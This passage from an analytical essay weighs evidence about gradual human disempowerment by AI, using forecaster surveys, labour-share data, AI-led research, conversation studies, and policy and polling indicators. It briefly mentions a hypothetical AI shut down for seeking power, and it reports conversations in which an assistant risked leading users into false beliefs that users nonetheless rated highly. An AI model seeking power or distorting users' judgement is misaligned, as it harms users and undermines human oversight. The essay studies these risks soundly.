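The institute also interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to try to find more informative questions (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Interviewers asked each person which events would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact thresholds, and eight superforecasters and 11 worried experts rated a selection. A question scored well if its answer would change people's estimates a lot and they were unsure what the answer would be, so a dramatic event that nobody expected scored badly.

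Of the questions due for an answer by 2030, one ranked first with both groups. It asks whether AI systems in any country will do at least one of these things:

- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population, or 0.5% of GDP, for over a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
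- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

The superforecasters gave this a 16% chance. If it happened, they would on average multiply their 0.25% estimate of extinction risk by about 13. The experts started at about 17% and would roughly double their estimate. One person's strong opinion accounted for much of the question's high score, and even this question gave the superforecasters only 3.6% of the information they would get from knowing whether extinction would occur.

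The question helps us judge gradual disempowerment because it describes harm done through administration, which is the kind Orsland risks. But such an event can be large without being permanent. Robodebt used much simpler software to raise unlawful debts against more than 1% of Australians, and the government eventually stopped it. To judge irreversibility, an observer should also ask what happened when people objected.

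Another question was whether AI would autonomously buy more than $1 million of goods and services a year. The superforecasters said this wouldn't change their estimate at all, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions for how much it would change the experts' estimate. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking unsupervised AI spending, and this result suggests that small amounts of it would change the estimates of only those people who are already worried.

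The survey also gives an example of double counting. The superforecasters considered four bad events separately: the administrative one, cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction, more than a million deaths from AI with no effective response, and an AI that its developers had to shut down for seeking power. On average, they multiplied their risk estimates by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 respectively. Multiplied together, these come to about 1,400, which would turn a 0.25% risk into 350%. When seven of them later considered all four events happening together, they raised their estimate only 10.7-fold. Their starting estimate was higher by then, at 0.94%, but that explains little of the difference. Most of it probably comes from overlap, since once one of these events has happened, the others are less surprising.

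All these results come from very small groups of forecasters, who had to guess quickly about remote possibilities. Anyone can now add a forecast at Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which hosts the four most informative questions, along with versions about how each answer would affect the risk.

### Measuring influence and the means of getting it back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment involves both people losing their influence and having no realistic means of restoring it. Each part needs its own indicators. If AI makes 90% of a country's official decisions but people could take them back within a month, that country is in less danger than one where AI makes 40% and people couldn't take back any.

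Most of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose are about the first part. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still make, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well voting still influences outcomes. They would also use the complexity of legislation to indicate whether people can still understand it, but tax codes were already incomprehensible long before AI. They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside standard to measure against.

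Repeated measurements would help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that human control over military systems could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before authority has passed to AI, and suggests tracking that control over time. In Orsland's tax office, the fall in overruled decisions was a warning sign, and a single measurement could not have shown it.

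#### Workers' share of income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures that Main Street Independent (2026) covered in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*. This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (Common Dreams, 2026) covers the same news, but its headline refers to GDP, which statisticians calculate from spending instead of incomes.

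The 49.6% is not comparable with the figure of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for the past century, because the two use different measures. DiSalvo and York report in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that the share was 50.4% in the second quarter on the same measure as the 49.6%, so it fell by less than one percentage point.

DiSalvo and York, economists at the Tax Foundation, argue that such figures make workers look worse off than they are. Nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers the wear and tear of buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents goes to taxes before households or owners receive it. A new tariff automatically lowers the workers' share, even though tariff revenue isn't profit. When they leave out these items, workers receive 68.3% of private income, compared with about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s.

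They are right that owners don't receive the other half. But in their own figures, the share that clearly goes to capital rises from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%. The gross measure also has the advantage of counting what companies spend to replace worn-out AI chips. That spending makes no owner richer, but if it keeps rising, a growing part of the economy will have little to do with what people buy or earn.

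It is harder to tell how much of the fall in workers' share of income AI has caused. Scheid (2026) attributes part of it to AI adoption, using a different measure, on which the share fell from 55.3% to 54.1% in a year. But Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI. DiSalvo and York also find that capital's share jumped most in 2020 and 2021, before today's AI tools. If the fall has older causes, people who doubt that AI will gradually take control would have expected it nearly as much as people who think it will, so it should raise the estimate only slightly. A fall concentrated in the industries that use AI most would be much more informative.

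#### Work inside AI companies

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This work was expected to be hard to automate. Some experts believe AI-driven research could make capabilities grow explosively, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of questions about it.

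The figure is better evidence about speed than about loss of control. It makes it more likely that AI will do most paid work well before 2060, but Anthropic's researchers still supervise Claude and presumably remember how to do the work. To judge whether the researchers were losing control, an outsider would need to know how often they reject Claude's proposals, how many mistakes they would catch if Claude made them deliberately in a test, and how much research would continue if Claude were switched off for a month.

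#### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations a day.

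Moderate or severe risks were concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, the researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief. This figure is probably too low because people seldom come back to report their regrets.

Users rated these conversations higher than average, which is the most relevant result for a gradual loss of control. If companies train AI partly on what users like, competition could favour systems that weaken people's judgement. The researchers also suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work drifted from what their human members valued.

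The researchers don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. By their definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost anything that matters. A sceptic could accept every number in the study and still expect developers to fix the problem.

#### Government and the military

The clearest recent evidence about military AI comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

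The dispute between the state and the AI company gives little indication of whether people are losing control to AI, because it was about which people control the AI. Believers can point out that the state wouldn't rule out autonomous weapons, and sceptics that it can overrule an AI company. Both are right, and the two points roughly cancel out. It would be more useful to know how many military and administrative decisions AI systems make without a person's approval, and whether that number is growing.

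### Concern is not reversal

Most Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The message of CBS News's October article on gradual disempowerment was that the time to prepare is now.

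Polls showing public worry about AI count slightly against the scenario, because a contented public would have fitted it even better. They are evidence that people can notice a problem, but people can still fail to fix a problem they have noticed, as Australians did for almost three years with Robodebt. A believer in the scenario who expects people to notice problems but fail to enforce corrections would also have predicted these polls.

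Forecasters have already had to decide how much public concern about AI should change their estimates. Six of the 11 worried participants in the 2023 experiment lowered theirs, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that three of the six gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention to the danger had grown. Another went from 21% to 18% because they thought it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk.

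More than three years later, the results are mixed. Congress has passed none of the three major US proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

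Even if Congress passed all three, they would mainly regulate dangerous models. A law that stops a company from releasing a model that helps people make weapons may do nothing for a ministry whose staff no longer know how to pay benefits themselves.

The European Union has gone further, but it has also postponed some of its rules. Its ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explained in July. High-risk systems include those that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits, and the duties include human oversight. So the EU quickly banned a product that no government or major industry depends on, and delayed the rules that would apply to a benefits office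 like Orsland's. The history of CFCs and fossil fuels would lead one to expect this. The delay isn't strong evidence of failure, though, because the duties still have start dates and may yet apply.

In November 2026, AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever hand over decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

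Statements like these are weak evidence, since both sides would expect executives to promise human control. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the problem. Orsland gave AI one task after another without ever asking it to govern, and by year 14 the tasks added up to most of what its government did.

Stronger evidence would be an enforced reversal, in which an institution that depended on AI took the work back and kept doing it itself. Suppose a sceptic gives a 60% chance that at least one large government will do this with a major service in the next five years, and a believer gives 20%. A reversal would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lower a 10% credence to about 4%, while no reversal would have a ratio of 2 and raise it to about 18%. The absence of a reversal would be much weaker evidence if nobody had tried one.

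### The current indicators together

The ratios in this table are rough judgements about the middling version of the outcome. A figure above 1 favours the scenario.

| Indicator | Latest reading | What a believer predicts | What a sceptic predicts | Direction of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of US gross domestic income | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 | A long fall as AI replaces people | A fall with older causes, which levels off | Slightly up (1.1) |
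| AI-led research and development at Anthropic | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Fast growth and weaker supervision | Slower growth wherever work needs judgement | Up (1.3) |
| Claude conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% in December 2025 | A rising rate, because users like these conversations | A low rate, which developers reduce | Slightly up (1.1) |
| AI in government and the military | The Pentagon refused limits on its use of Claude | States give AI more freedom to act | States keep AI companies under control | None (1.0) |
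| US public opinion | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Worry that changes little | Worry that leads to laws | Slightly down (0.9) |
| US bills | Three proposals, no law | Bills that stall or leave automation alone | A binding law within a few years | None yet (1.0) |
| EU rules | One new ban, high-risk duties postponed | Easy bans pass and costly duties slip again | The duties apply on the new dates | Slightly up (1.1) |
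| Dispute over handing decisions to AI | Company leaders defend human control | Promises that don't affect what companies automate | Promises that outsiders can check | None (1.0) |

Multiplying all eight ratios gives about 1.6, which would raise a 10% credence to 15%. That is probably too high, because the readings overlap. Better AI systems could explain part of both the research figure and the fall in the workers' share, and public worry helps to explain the bills. A combined ratio of about 1.3 seems more reasonable, and would raise 10% to about 13%. Someone who already knew these facts when they chose 10% shouldn't change their estimate.

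A reader who disagrees with a ratio can replace it, but none of these eight readings could sensibly take anyone from 1% to 50%, which would require a combined ratio of 99. Most of the rows measure how much AI does or how people feel about it. Hardly any measure whether people could take the work back, although the model of shrinking chances of correction suggests that this matters most.

### Observations that would change people's minds

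A sceptic expects people to regain control when they want it badly enough, so the most persuasive evidence would be a serious attempt that failed. Several observations would qualify:

- A government with the legal power, the money and public support tries to return a major service to people, and four years later AI systems still make most of the decisions.
- A court orders an automated system to stop, and the system keeps running because nobody can provide the service without it.
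- Workers' share of income falls by a third or more on one unchanged measure in several large economies, voters elect parties that promise to tax automated companies, and tax law stays the same.
- Countries that insist on human approval fall so far behind that they give it up one after another.

The first of these would nearly settle the weak version of the outcome, which requires it in only one democracy. It might warrant a ratio of 3 for the middling version and hardly more than 1 for the strong version, because one country's failure is little evidence that every other country will fail forever. The last would matter more for the strong version, since it would mean competition was removing the exceptions.

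Believers expect dependence to harden over time and competition to punish anyone who resists it. They should become less worried if they saw any of the following:

- A heavily automated ministry or company goes back to human decision-makers within a few years, works nearly as well, and is still doing so five years later.
- Staff who haven't done a job for a decade relearn it in weeks, so that the chance of correction hardly shrinks.
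- A regulator shuts down a profitable system because no person was really overseeing it, and the company's rivals don't take its customers.
- AI does most of the office work in some country for ten years, and elections there still change the budget.

None of these four pieces of evidence would show that a permanent loss of control is impossible. But a believer who wouldn't lower their estimate after seeing all four is no longer treating the claim as a forecast.

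Some of this evidence will take decades to arrive, and in the meantime a single credence can hide how much people don't know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about AI, and illustrates this with a die. One side has a star, and three hidden sides might have one, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. In the mathematics the paper recommends, the lower figure is called "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". Revealing a hidden side narrows the range whether or not it has a star.

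Drills would do the same for automated services. If Orslanders had to spend a week running a service that AI had run for ten years, a believer might give a 50% chance of failure and a sceptic 10%. A failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 and raise a 10% credence to 36%, while a success would lower it to about 6%. Five drills in the same ministry wouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence, because the same people would be doing the work each time, but drills in five different countries would come much closer.
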